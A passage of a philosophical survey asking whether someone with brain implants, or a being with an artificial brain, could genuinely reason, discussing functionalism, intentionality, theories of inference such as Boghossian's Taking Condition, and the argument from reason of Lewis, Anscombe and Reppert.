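# Whether a person with brain implants, or a being with an artificial brain, could genuinely reason

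## What is being asked about implants and artificial brains

Reasoning is moving from some thoughts to another because the first support the second, or seem to. Someone who sees wet pavement and concludes that it has rained has reasoned, even if it hasn't rained. Everyone agrees that some creatures with living brains can reason, but philosophers of mind disagree about whether reasoning requires a living brain. The disagreement bears on people who think with the help of an electronic device in the head, and on hypothetical beings with entirely artificial brains. The question is whether they genuinely reason or only produce the outputs that reasoning would produce.

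### Four cases

The phrase "brain implant" covers devices that do very different jobs. A *repair implant* does the work of a damaged part inside a person's own thinking. Suppose a stroke destroys the tissue a woman uses to hold a telephone number in mind while she looks for a pen, and a chip now holds the number instead. She still does the looking and deciding herself. An *answer implant* places a finished conclusion in a person's mind. Suppose an engineer wonders whether a bridge will bear a lorry. A device in his head computes the load, and he finds himself convinced that the bridge will hold, though he has done none of the reasoning.

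The same chip could count as a repair implant or an answer implant, depending on what it contributes to the person's thinking. It is close to a repair implant if it supplies one sum in a calculation that the engineer otherwise does himself, and it is an answer implant if it supplies the conclusion. Some cases will be mixed.

A *replaced brain* is a human brain in which engineers have replaced every neuron, step by step, with artificial parts. The parts need not be artificial neurons. In *Mindless Thought Experiments*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier describes a version in which a radio transceiver replaces each neuron and exchanges signals with a nearby computer, until the whole brain runs as software. A *built brain* was artificial from the start, so it was never a human brain that someone used to reason.

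The most famous artificial brains are the fictional "positronic brains" that control the robots in the stories Isaac Asimov began to write in 1940. The name comes from the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, which the physicist Carl Anderson discovered in 1932. According to World Wide Words' *Positronic*, Asimov wanted a scientific-sounding term that would make the brains seem futuristic. He was not quite the first to use the word, since the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *positronic* lists a "positronic" screen in a 1936 story by James Blish. The stories don't explain how the brains would work, though "Liar!", from 1941, gives the number of operations needed to manufacture one as 75,234. Positrons react catastrophically with ordinary matter, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Positronic Robots* dismisses the idea as "sheer double-talk, as Asimov was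 the first to admit". It also cites the critic David Langford's remark that such a brain would continually give off hard radiation. No working design exists, and the term is useful mainly as a name for any wholly artificial brain, whatever its parts.

### Four meanings of "genuine"

The question of whether such a being "genuinely" reasons covers at least four things. One is whether it reaches right answers, or at least answers as good as a competent person's. Another is whether it reaches them by the right process. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave the name "psychologism" to the doctrine that process matters. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, and one could still lack intelligence because of how it processes information. Block also gives the example that the same arm movements may be throwing or a dance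 to get rid of ants, depending on their mental cause.

Another question is whether the thoughts mean anything to the thinker. The sentence "The ferry has gone" means something to a stranded traveller but not to the notice board that displays it. Finally, the question may be about phenomenal consciousness, or whether there is something it is like for that being to think the problem through.

An example shows the difference. The last ferry leaves at six, and at seven a traveller asks whether he can still cross tonight. The clerk compares the two times and says no. Beside her, a machine stores every question a traveller might type at every minute of the day, each with a reply that the staff wrote in advance. It finds the matching line and prints "No". The answer is right, but the machine doesn't work it out from the time of the last sailing, so on Block's view it has the wrong kind of internal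 process; any reasoning was done earlier, by the staff. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, argues instead that the linguistic behaviour of his own imagined machine counts against it, not the nature of its inner processes.

If the list is replaced with a program that stores the timetable, compares the two times and derives the reply, the process looks much more like the clerk's. But it remains open whether "six" means anything to the machine. John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which a man follows rules for arranging symbols he does not understand, is about this question. Even if "six" did mean something to the machine, the machine might still have no experience at all.

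Doubts about the four cases therefore concern different things. The engineer with the answer implant has a correct belief, understands it, and is conscious while he holds it, but he did not work out the verdict from the load himself. Doubts about the repair implant also concern process, but they are weaker because most of the process is still the person's own. A sceptic about a built brain can accept all its answers and still doubt its process, understanding and consciousness. Two people may even agree on every fact about how a built brain works and still disagree about whether it "really" reasons, because one means the quality of its answers and the other means experience.

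### Whether the material matters

The *substrate* of a mind is the material it runs on, such as neurons or silicon. *Functionalism* is the best-known reason for thinking that the substrate does not matter in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), a state counts as a thought or a pain because of its role in a larger system: what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it produces. Its internal make-up matters only as a means of filling that role.

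The belief that it will rain tends to arise from a look at the weather report, and it leads a person to carry an umbrella if he also wants to stay dry. Someone who enjoys singing in the rain may believe just as firmly that it will rain and leave the umbrella at home. Functionalism allows for this dependence on other mental states, unlike the older doctrine of behaviourism, which tried to define mental states solely by dispositions to behave. On the functionalist account, anything with a state that plays the right causal role has the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares this to the way anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap.

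Functionalists disagree about how finely to describe the functional role, and this matters for artificial brains. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, distinguishes two main versions of functionalism. Mainstream functionalism requires the right organisation throughout, including the wiring between the neurons that receive input and the neurons that send output. Input-output functionalism, a version of which he defends, requires only that outputs depend on inputs in the right way. A replacement brain that copied the original neuron for neuron would satisfy both versions, but an artificial brain with quite different wiring might satisfy only the input-output version.

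*AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds a similar split over language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. If functionalists define belief and desire by their roles in everyday psychology, such agents seem able to have both. Functionalists who take the roles from scientific psychology may deny that the agents have either, because their internal workings differ so much from those of humans.

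*Multiple realisation* is the occurrence of one mental kind in several different materials. *On multiple realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017) compares mental kinds to watches, which people define by what they do and can build from many sorts of parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that humans rely on the hippocampus for memory and bees on structures called mushroom bodies, and it allows that silicon chips might one day do the same work, which would make them repair implants.

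Hilary Putnam brought the idea into philosophy in 1967 as an argument against identity theory, the view that every type of mental state is a type of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his argument in two premises. The first is that some mental kinds can occur in distinct physical kinds, as pain does in mammals, reptiles and octopuses, whose nervous systems differ widely. The second is that a mental kind that can occur in distinct physical kinds cannot be identical with any one of them. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical with any single physical kind. The argument is valid, so critics have to reject a premise, and recent critics have disputed the claim that the same mental kind occurs in different kinds of tissue.

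Their favourite case is an experiment that redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could afterwards see to some extent, which looks like one function in two materials. However, they saw much worse than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, which suggests that processing vision had made the tissue more like ordinary visual tissue. Evidence of this kind concerns what has already occurred in nature. The case for an artificial brain that reasons needs only the weaker claim that reasoning *could* occur in another material, and neither the ferrets nor the bees can settle that. Success with memory doesn't automatically extend to reasoning either, since storing a fact is simpler than drawing a conclusion from it.

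In discussing what he calls organicism, Pelczar separates two views on which the substrate matters. Block's more recent view is that biology contributes something beyond any function, at least to consciousness. The philosopher Rosa Cao holds that biology matters to consciousness because only living material can carry out the necessary functions. If Cao is right, a conscious silicon brain could be impossible even if functionalism is true.

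### What a thought is about

Beliefs are about things, a property philosophers call *intentionality*. The term has no special connection to intending to do something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg isn't about anything. This relation is odd because people have held beliefs about phlogiston, which doesn't exist.

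A state has *original intentionality* if it is about something by itself, and *derived intentionality* if it gets its aboutness from an interpreter. Ink marks on a page can be about Napoleon, but only because people who have heard of Napoleon use such marks to communicate about him. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives maps and petrol gauges as further examples of derived intentionality, and defines original intentionality more strictly as intentionality that cannot be explained in terms of other intentional phenomena. Original intentionality need not be non-physical. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) calls it "intrinsic" and ties it to meaning for the subject, but leaves room for a physical basis.

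Dennett and Haugeland use a soft-drink machine to illustrate derived intentionality. Each time the machine accepts an American quarter, it enters an internal state that its owners can read as "quarter received". If a worthless slug puts it into that state, the machine has made a mistake. Somebody then ships the machine to Panama, where the local quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as a quarter. The state now stands for quarter-balboas, and an American quarter has become a kind of slug, though nothing inside the machine has changed. What its states mean and which of them are errors depend entirely on the people who use it.

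Many philosophers have thought that the states of a built brain could have only derived meaning, because any artefact is a tool and has only the meanings its makers and users give it. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument", and they think the most promising theories of mind deny original intentionality to human mental representations as well. If those theories are right, derived meaning is not a defect peculiar to machines. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that Dennett's case against original intentionality fails for the contents of thoughts.

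The same dispute now arises over language models. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that these systems cannot have even the implicit intentions that meaningful speech requires, while *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) takes the opposite side. But meaningful output would not by itself show that the words mean anything to the system. The traveller can learn from the ferry machine's slip that he is stranded, even if "No" means nothing to the machine.

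### Neighbouring questions

Being rational is different from being capable of reasoning. A gambler watches red come up five times and bets on black because black is "due". He has reasoned, because he takes the run of reds to support the bet, but he has reasoned badly, because it does not. A roulette wheel cannot reason at all, and nobody calls it irrational. Thomas Hobbes described reasoning in 1651 as a kind of "reckoning", like addition and subtraction. Even if his theory is wrong, the comparison is useful, because a child who adds seven and five and gets thirteen has still added. Mistakes by a built brain, or by a person with a repair implant, would therefore not show that no reasoning had taken place, and a perfect record would not show that it had, as the machine with the list illustrates.

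Whether someone whose brain has been replaced is still the same person is also a separate question from whether they can reason. If the original person no longer exists and a new person has their memories, the new person may still be able to draw a conclusion from premises. *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity* argues that some questions about identity would have answers for genuine persons but probably have none for robots, and concludes that robots cannot be persons. Even if this argument is sound, it would need the further premise that only persons can reason to show that robots cannot.

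The ability to suffer is also distinct from the ability to reason. A newborn baby can presumably suffer before it can reason about anything, and a built brain might conceivably reason without being able to suffer. Pelczar, for example, identifies cognitive properties with input-output properties, but holds that conscious experience merely accompanies such properties as a matter of natural law. Some philosophers deny that thought and experience can be separated so cleanly. If reasoning requires experience, a built brain without experience could only appear to reason.

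## Theories of what makes a process reasoning

In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012) asks how inferring something differs from merely having one thought after another. In his example, a man wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Boghossian's question matters for brain implants because the answer determines which parts of this episode a device could take over while the man still did the reasoning.

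Boghossian considers only reasoning from beliefs to beliefs, not reasoning about what to do, and only reasoning that a person does consciously and voluntarily. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1), such as seeing that one object is farther away than another, from slow, effortful thinking (System 2), such as checking a complex logical argument. The rain inference falls between the two, because it takes almost no effort but the man draws the conclusion himself and can say why. Boghossian calls it "System 1.5" and wants a theory that covers all reasoning from that level up.

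This restriction removes one bad argument against implants, which is that the man does not himself do the switching inside a chip. He does not do the firing of his neurons either. Both processes could be part of how he reasons, and a theory has to explain when each one is.

Inference requires more than believing the premises and then the conclusion, even if believing the premises causes the belief in the conclusion. Boghossian borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga in which a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief helped cause the second, but he did not infer one from the other. A direct causal link isn't enough either. Boghossian also imagines a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" directly and regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering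 in the world, which looks like association rather than inference.

### The Taking Condition

To explain what the depressive lacks, Boghossian draws on Gottlob Frege, who held that to infer is to judge something because one is aware of other truths that justify it. Boghossian relaxes this so that people can reason from false premises and can be wrong about what their premises support. Under his *Taking Condition*, someone infers a conclusion only if he takes his premises to support it and reaches it because he does. The man in the rain example takes last night's rain to support his conclusion about the streets, whereas the depressive does not take his own fun to support anything about the suffering of others.

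The condition fits the idea that reasoning is something people do, with the aim of working out what their beliefs support. Boghossian thinks it also explains why a mathematician should worry on learning that his premises make his conclusion only probable, while a scientist need not. This is because the mathematician took his premises to guarantee the conclusion, whereas the scientist took his only to make it likely. The condition would also explain why no ordinary person could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from the axioms, but without a proof, such a person cannot see them as supporting it.

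McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, find these arguments unconvincing. People can reason without any view on whether their premises guarantee the conclusion or only make it likely. In the Fermat case, whatever prevents people from seeing the axioms as support for the theorem may also directly prevent them from inferring it. They also consider someone who infers from his horoscope that he will pass a test, while judging that the horoscope is no evidence of this. He is plainly irrational, but this suggests only that a reasoner should not think that his premises fail to support his conclusion. Someone can meet that requirement without thinking about support at all.

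### The regress of inference

The main difficulty for the Taking Condition goes back to Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but not the conclusion. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, that if the original premises are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise grants it and still won't accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs another premise to link the enlarged set to the conclusion, and so on without end.

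Suppose the man's "taking" is a belief that his conclusion about the streets follows from his two premises. If he has to use this belief as a premise, he now has three premises, and the Taking Condition requires him to take all three to support the conclusion. That takes another belief, which becomes a fourth premise, and so on without end, so he never reaches the conclusion.

Boghossian considers treating the belief as part of the background instead. But a conclusion rests on its premises and not on background beliefs, and a theory of inference is supposed to explain what this resting is. Such beliefs also seem too sophisticated for some reasoners. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, thinks that his friend would not have left it near his hiding place, and decides that his friend must be behind the hedge. The boy seems to have reasoned, but he may have no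 concept of one proposition following from another.

Boghossian then considers a woman who adopts the rule of answering any email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. When she follows this rule, she treats the arrival of such an email as a reason to reply, so rule-following seems to include taking. Rules also explain why inference is so general. Someone who knows almost nothing about Malament-Hogarth space-times can still reason that if they have no Cauchy surface, and this is one of them, then it has no Cauchy surface.

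But to follow the email rule, the woman has to notice that an email has arrived and infer that she must now reply. If every inference follows a rule, and following a rule always requires an inference, nobody can make the first one. In 2012 Boghossian responded by treating rule-following as unanalysable, and admitted that this made it hard to see what natural process inference could be. If so, the difficulty arises for neurons as much as for silicon, and it gives no reason to prefer a living brain.

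Boghossian later became more optimistic. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he argues that people take premises to support a conclusion because of an intuition, a state in which something simply seems true to them. Intuitions don't need justification from earlier inferences, so a thinker can start from one. To show that the thinker can also act on it without a further inference, Boghossian gives the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. When it does, the player hits one, apparently without first drawing any conclusion.

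Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, replies that the tennis player does draw a conclusion, though not consciously. The player combines his conditional intention with his belief that the ball is coming to his left, and forms the intention to hit a backhand now. If Smithies is right, the example depends on the kind of inference it was supposed to avoid. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, raises a more general worry about replacing the belief that the premises support the conclusion with an intuition or some other attitude. If an inference needs an attitude to support it, that attitude seems to need support in turn.

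### Which inferences count

Boghossian's later paper also grades inferences by how explicit they are. In "Inference 2.0", a person considers a premise, asks what follows, sees that it supports a conclusion, and knows the principle that makes the step good. In Inference 1.75, she sees the support but doesn't know the principle. The rain inference is at 1.5, because the man doesn't consciously ask what follows or think about whether the premise supports the conclusion. Children's inferences are at 1.25, because a child may not be capable of such thoughts.

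Boghossian argues that the aim and the taking are tacitly present in the lower grades, so the Taking Condition still applies to them. He compares this to unlocking a phone. A practised user no longer thinks about the steps, but her grasp of them still guides her hand, and she tries to recall them when something goes wrong.

People also apply the word "inference" to processes below these grades, in animals, the human visual system and computers. Boghossian excludes all of these from inference in his sense, which has to establish the thinker's reasons for a belief, allow others to assess those reasons as good or bad, and make the thinker responsible for having reasoned well or badly. He excludes machines because "we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning", though we might blame their designers or users.

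He excludes the visual system on the same ground, even though it consists of living neurons, so his objection is not to silicon. It would not apply to an artificial brain that controlled its own thinking and could properly answer for its mistakes.

Smithies doubts that responsibility is the right test even for humans. Toddlers act for reasons, although nobody holds them responsible for what they do. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to have inferred who is there. If Smithies is right about toddlers, a machine might be able to reason even if nobody holds it responsible for what it does.

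### Reasoning without taking

Some philosophers respond to the regress by giving up the Taking Condition. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, points out that even its defenders must allow some step that a thinker properly makes without first registering that it is in order, and he sees no reason why an inference cannot be such a step. On his Simple Proposal, a thinker infers a conclusion when he accepts some premises and moves to accept the conclusion for the reason that he accepts those premises.

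Wright compares this to ordinary action. A woman wants a beer, believes there is a six-pack in the fridge, and heads for the kitchen. Her desire and belief are her reasons for going, but she doesn't also have to think of them as good reasons. He treats the basic rules of logic as standards people must largely meet in order to have beliefs at all, not as instructions they consult. He acknowledges that this view has a problem with bad reasoning. Some people regularly make the same invalid inference, and a standard they fail to meet can't explain why they still count as inferring.

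McHugh and Way reach a similar position by distinguishing taking premises to support a conclusion from treating them as support. A reasoner treats his premises as support if he uses them in a way that would be appropriate only if they supported his conclusion. He can do this without representing them as support. One might compare a walker who treats a branch as strong enough to hold him without thinking about its strength.

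Smithies argues that inference need not be conscious. For example, you might go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because of the weather forecast, and wake up knowing that they will. You inferred this from what you know about the forecast and your friend, and you could bring that knowledge to mind if someone asked.

Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues that people can also be unable to identify the grounds for their conclusions. In her example, a man queuing in a post office comes to think that the clerk is kind because of her tone of voice, her friendly manner and the way she handles the packages, but he could not say that these are his reasons. His judgement is still better or worse depending on how good those grounds are, which Siegel regards as the hallmark of inference. She describes inference as a distinctive way of responding to information,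 and illustrates it with contrasting cases without offering an analysis. Someone who moves from one thought to another because the words rhyme is not inferring, and neither is someone who thinks of pepper whenever they think of salt.

In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris keeps the Taking Condition but rejects the idea that reasoning is rule-following. On his account, understanding a statement means knowing which possible states of the world would make it true. For example, Alma is playing poker and holds the ace of hearts. When she considers whether Beth has four aces, she sees that Beth has them in no possibility where Alma holds that card. Since Alma already believes that she holds it, recognising this *is* coming to believe that Beth does not have four aces. She doesn't need a further step from taking to concluding, so the regress does not begin. Valaris accepts that his account relies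 on skills, such as considering possibilities, that themselves need explaining.

Melis suggests that taking might be a feeling. In some experiments, humans and other animals have to tell dense patterns from sparse ones, and they can skip a trial to avoid a penalty for a mistake. They tend to skip borderline cases, which Melis explains by feelings of uncertainty. Similarly, a feeling that a step is right might lead a reasoner to draw a conclusion without thinking about whether the premises support it. Melis notes that such feelings can be wrong, since in studies of deductive reasoning they tracked a conclusion's plausibility more closely than its validity.

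### Basing and deviant causes

A theory of reasoning has to separate a person's reasons for a belief from the belief's other causes, whether or not the theory includes the Taking Condition. *Basing* is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Inference is one kind of basing, in which the reasons come from other things the person accepts. A belief that the sky is blue can instead be based directly on how the sky looks.

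Philosophers call it a *deviant causal chain* when one belief causes another, but in the wrong way for the second to be based on the first. The coffee stain is an example, but the chain need not be long. Smithies quotes a case from John Turri in which a man called Wilt believes that the lettuce has wilted. Because of a malfunction in his neurons, this belief directly causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season, even though the state of the lettuce is not his reason for believing it.

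Adding a state of taking does not solve the problem. Smithies imagines that the depressive mistakenly takes his own fun to show that the world is full of suffering, and that this causes him, by association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. That is obviously not an inference. If the same process had instead caused him to believe that the world is full of suffering, he would have satisfied the Taking Condition and still not have inferred anything. Boghossian agrees that the taking must cause the conclusion "in the right way", but does not claim to say what that way is. Wright likewise does not analyse acting for a reason, and Smithies doubts that anyone can explain inference in more basic terms.

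Melis offers a partial test, adapted from an example by the philosopher Errol Lord. Sam believes that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. Her evidence is good, because the two teams played each other that day, but she hates Real Madrid so much that she would have drawn the same conclusion from almost any belief. A genuine reasoner is sensitive to whether the premises reasonably support the conclusion, and gives the conclusion up if she loses a premise and has no other grounds. One can apply this test to someone with an implant without looking inside his head. For instance, one can ask whether the man in the rain example would still believe that the streets were wet if he learned that he had only dreamt the rain.

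### The rain inference with an implant

Suppose a stroke has damaged the man's memory, and a repair implant now stores the information that it rained last night. He recalls it when he wakes, combines it with what he knows about rain and streets, and draws his conclusion. All of the theories can count him as reasoning if he believes the stored information. Smithies suggests that a representation may belong to a person, and not just to one of his subsystems, only if he can bring its content to consciousness, as this man can.

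A more difficult repair replaces the tissue that takes him from the premises to the conclusion. The chip might do what the tissue did, so that he understands the premises, sees that the streets must be wet, and would change his mind if he learned that he had dreamt the rain. He would then meet all the theories' requirements. Valaris distinguishes what a person does when he reasons from how his brain carries it out, and the chip would change only the latter. But if the chip merely detects a thought about rain and triggers a thought about wet streets, the man is in the same position as Wilt.

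An answer implant leaves out the premises. A sensor outside detects water on the road, and a chip makes the man believe that the streets are wet. Keith Lehrer described a similar device in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon implants a very accurate thermometer in Mr Truetemp without telling him, connected to a small computer that produces thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from and never checks them. One day he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees.

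Lehrer was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Truetemp's device is reliable and his belief is true, but Lehrer held that Truetemp does not know the temperature because he has no idea that his thought is correct. A reliabilist can reply that Truetemp does know it, just as people with good eyesight know what is in front of them without understanding how their eyes work. People whom researchers have asked about the case disagree on whether Truetemp knows the temperature.

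Even if Truetemp knows the temperature, he has not inferred it. Wright's proposal does not apply to him because he accepts no premises. Nor does he take anything to support his belief, which Boghossian and Valaris require. The cyclist who wakes up knowing that her friend will cancel also finds that she already has the answer, but her answer depends on other things she knows and can cite, while Truetemp can cite only the thought itself.

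Siegel's theory is harder to apply, because she allows people to infer from information they don't know they have. If the thermometer's reading counted as Truetemp's own information, he might be inferring the temperature from it. But Siegel sets aside transitions from states of early vision that have no power to justify beliefs, and the reading looks more like one of those states.

Truetemp can still reason from the belief once he has it, for example by concluding that he should stay indoors. If someone tells him about the device, he can also reason *to* the belief, by inferring that it is probably 104 degrees because the device is accurate and indicates that temperature. He would then be relying on the device as other people rely on a weather report. The engineer whose implant convinces him that the bridge will hold could do the same.

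The hardest case is a device that waits until the man has both premises in mind and then produces the conclusion, together with a feeling that it follows. Valaris discusses a similar case, in which a hypnotist gives someone a disposition to believe that he hears trumpets whenever he believes that it is raining, and a separate disposition for this to seem right to him. Valaris denies that this is reasoning, because the sense of rightness plays no part in producing the belief.

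A better-designed device could make the feeling itself produce the belief. On Melis's account, and perhaps on Boghossian's later one, the man would then come close to counting as a reasoner, even though the device had arranged everything. Wright leaves open the related question of whether someone has inferred a conclusion if he accepts it because he takes another person's word that his premises support it. Boghossian holds that in basic cases the taking must come from an intuition, not from testimony. An intuition produced by a device doesn't clearly belong to either category.

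Sam's case suggests a way to divide these devices. If the device would produce the same feeling for any conclusion its designer chose, the man is no more sensitive than Sam to whether the premises support the conclusion. If it produces the feeling only when the premises do support the conclusion, and he can still examine the step and reject it, it is hard to say what the device lacks that healthy tissue has.

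### Whether the theories name a material

None of these theories includes neurons or silicon among its conditions for inference. If the surgeon had grown Truetemp's device from living human neurons and everything else were the same, Truetemp would still have beliefs about the temperature that he could not account for, and he still would not have inferred them. Wilt's neurons are his own, but that doesn't make the lettuce his reason for a belief about football. The man with the memory chip, by contrast, reasons with the help of silicon.

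An implant's role in the process therefore matters more than what it is made of. It also matters what the chip responds to and whether the man can correct the result, because the chip that replaces the tissue between premises and conclusion occupies the same position whether it transmits his understanding or bypasses it.

What a brain is made of could still matter. Nobody has said what the "right way" of causing a conclusion is, so perhaps only living tissue can do it, although none of these philosophers gives a reason to think so. Some of the theories also rely on conscious states, such as intuitions or feelings of rightness. If only living tissue can produce those states, these theories indirectly require living tissue. A person with an implant could still meet that requirement, because the rest of their brain could produce the conscious states, but an artificial brain could not.

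The theories are also harder to apply to an artificial brain because its parts do not belong to a human reasoner. Boghossian quotes Philip Pettit's argument that a certain kind of robot cannot reason because it has no attitudes about propositions. It therefore cannot ask itself whether two propositions are consistent and let the answer guide what it believes. Pettit's objection would not apply to a robot that could do this, whatever it was made of.

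## The argument that physical causes cannot be reasons

The theories of inference assume that a person's view of his premises can affect what he concludes. Some philosophers argue that this would be impossible if everything in a brain had only physical causes. This *argument from reason* is older than C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, but its best-known version is in his book *Miracles* (1947; original text online at Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015). Lewis argued against naturalism, the doctrine that nothing exists except nature and that nature is a single interlocked system in which every event results from the whole.

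Lewis begins with two reasons why a man might think a dog dangerous. In one case, he has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. In the other, a black dog bit him in childhood, this dog is black, and he has feared black dogs ever since. Both explain his belief, but only the first gives anyone else a reason to share it. Lewis turns the contrast into a rule and applies it to all thought:

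1. No thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought.
3. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid.
4. That includes the thinking that led people to naturalism, so naturalism undermines any argument for it.

On this view, the best scientific reasoning is worth no more than ideas caused by a piece of bone pressing on the brain.

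### Anscombe's reply and Lewis's revision

Elizabeth Anscombe criticised Lewis's argument in a paper she read to Oxford's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. She points out in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* that Lewis treats "irrational" and "non-rational" causes as the same. Prejudice and wishful thinking are irrational, but a physiological process is only non-rational. People ignore a man with delirium tremens who says the house is full of snakes because they already know that men in his condition see things that aren't there. They have no such evidence against beliefs with physiological causes in general.

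She also holds that a "full explanation" can leave further questions to ask. Suppose a physiologist could explain every movement of a mathematician's hand in writing out a proof. He would have treated the proof as a series of events and would not have considered whether its conclusion follows, which one can find out only by reading the proof.

Lewis could reply that the mathematician must also believe the conclusion *because* of the proof. If physical causes already account for her belief, the proof seems to have no part in it. Anscombe compares this to a man who claims to have killed someone by an act of will, when somebody else shot the victim through the heart. But she thinks the comparison fails, because people who give their reasons are not citing causes of the kind that science discovers. Someone may explain that she half-turned towards the door because she thought she saw a friend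 coming in. Her explanation doesn't rest on having observed that one sort of event regularly follows another. Anscombe concludes that if a man has good reasons that are "genuinely his reasons", his thought is rational "whatever causal statements we make about him".

The philosopher Victor Reppert, the argument's main recent defender, replies in *Anscombe's concession to Lewis* (2007) that calling a person's reasons "genuinely his" already makes a claim about what produces and sustains his belief. This seems right. Sam, who hates Real Madrid, can cite good evidence that they lost, but she would have believed it on almost any evidence. If physical causes made everyone like Sam, people's ability to recite valid arguments would not be reassuring.

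Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition under the title *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*. According to *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011), he replaced ten of its paragraphs with twenty-five new ones and removed every use of the word "irrational". The new version depends on the difference between two senses of "because". In "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", the word introduces a cause. In "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet", it introduces a ground, since his staying in bed is evidence of the illness and didn't cause it.

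A thought that concludes a train of reasoning needs both a cause and a ground. It needs a cause because it is an event, and without a ground it is worthless as a conclusion. But a ground doesn't cause a belief merely by being a ground. If it did, anyone who thought "This is glass" would immediately draw every conclusion that follows from it. Lewis therefore says that one thought causes another "not by being, but by being *seen to be*, a ground for it". This is close to what Boghossian later called the Taking Condition.

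The argument's first step is now that a person has not reasoned to a belief if the belief can be fully explained without mentioning that he recognized that the grounds support it. Lewis compares this with hearing. If a bad cold fully explains a ringing in someone's ears, the ringing is not a case of hearing. He argues that naturalism, which explains thoughts by earlier events in nature, always leaves out this recognition.

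Anscombe thought Lewis's new version much better. In 1981 she wrote that her earlier criticisms had been fair but had missed the depth of the problem. She said nobody yet had an answer to his question of how the grounds for a belief are connected with its occurrence. She also complained that he had not examined his crucial idea, an act of knowing that depends only on what is known.

A naturalist can object that an explanation may include something without naming it. A chemist could trace everything the lobster did to Grandfather's body without using the word "ill", and Grandfather would still be ill. In the same way, a complete account of a brain might include a person's seeing that a conclusion follows, but describe it only as activity in neurons. Lewis needs a reason to think that activity in neurons could not be that act of seeing. Alvin Plantinga's evolutionary argument is different because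 it concerns whether unguided evolution would have given people reliable minds, according to an essay on Internet Infidels.

### Reppert's version and the case of computers

Reppert (1998), in *The Argument from Reason*, directs the argument at "mechanistic materialism", which combines three claims. Physical causes have no purposes, nothing non-physical affects the physical world, and the physical facts fix all the others. His case amounts to this:

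1. When someone draws a conclusion rationally, what the premises say helps to cause the new belief, and so does his grasp of the logic.
2. If mechanistic materialism is true, the physical causes of each event in his brain are sufficient for it, and physics mentions neither meaning nor logic.
3. So if mechanistic materialism is true, meaning and logic make no difference to what he concludes.
4. So if it is true, nobody has ever accepted anything, including mechanistic materialism, because of an argument.

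The weak point is the move from 2 to 3, because one event can have correct explanations at several levels. Reppert agrees that this often happens. "Peg" isn't a term in physics, but the positions of a peg's particles make it round, and its roundness explains why it fits a round hole. An injured duck could swim with artificial webbing made of quite different molecules if the webbing had the right large-scale structure. Reppert calls this structural compatibility.

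Money is different because nothing in the structure of a banknote makes it money. That depends on what people agree to accept. The economic explanation fits the physical one only because of the minds behind that agreement, which Reppert calls conventional compatibility. He puts computers in the same group, arguing that they follow logic because people who reason built them to model their own thinking. He quotes the philosopher William Hasker, who says that a computer is no more an independent source of rational thought than a television set is of news.

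*The computer objection* (2007) applies this to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Reppert says that physical causes alone produced the victory only if they alone also produced the thinking of Deep Blue's programmers, which is the point in dispute. He also imagines a world without chess in which two computers appear by magic in the Gobi desert and go through the same physical states as two chess programs in a real match. He holds that they would not be playing chess, because nobody would be there to give the states that meaning.

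The objection that the computer owes its logical behaviour to its designers is separate from the objection that its states mean nothing apart from its users. A simple machine shows how much each objection establishes.

### A circuit that derives q

Jerry Fodor is the philosopher most closely associated with the reply that a machine's physical steps can conform to the logical relations between its states. Logical relations often depend on the form of sentences. For example, "q" follows from "p" and "if p then q", whatever p and q stand for. If each sentence is a physical pattern, a machine can respond to the pattern's shape, as a lock responds to the shape of a key. If the machine is built the right way, it will derive only true sentences from true ones, without using their meanings.

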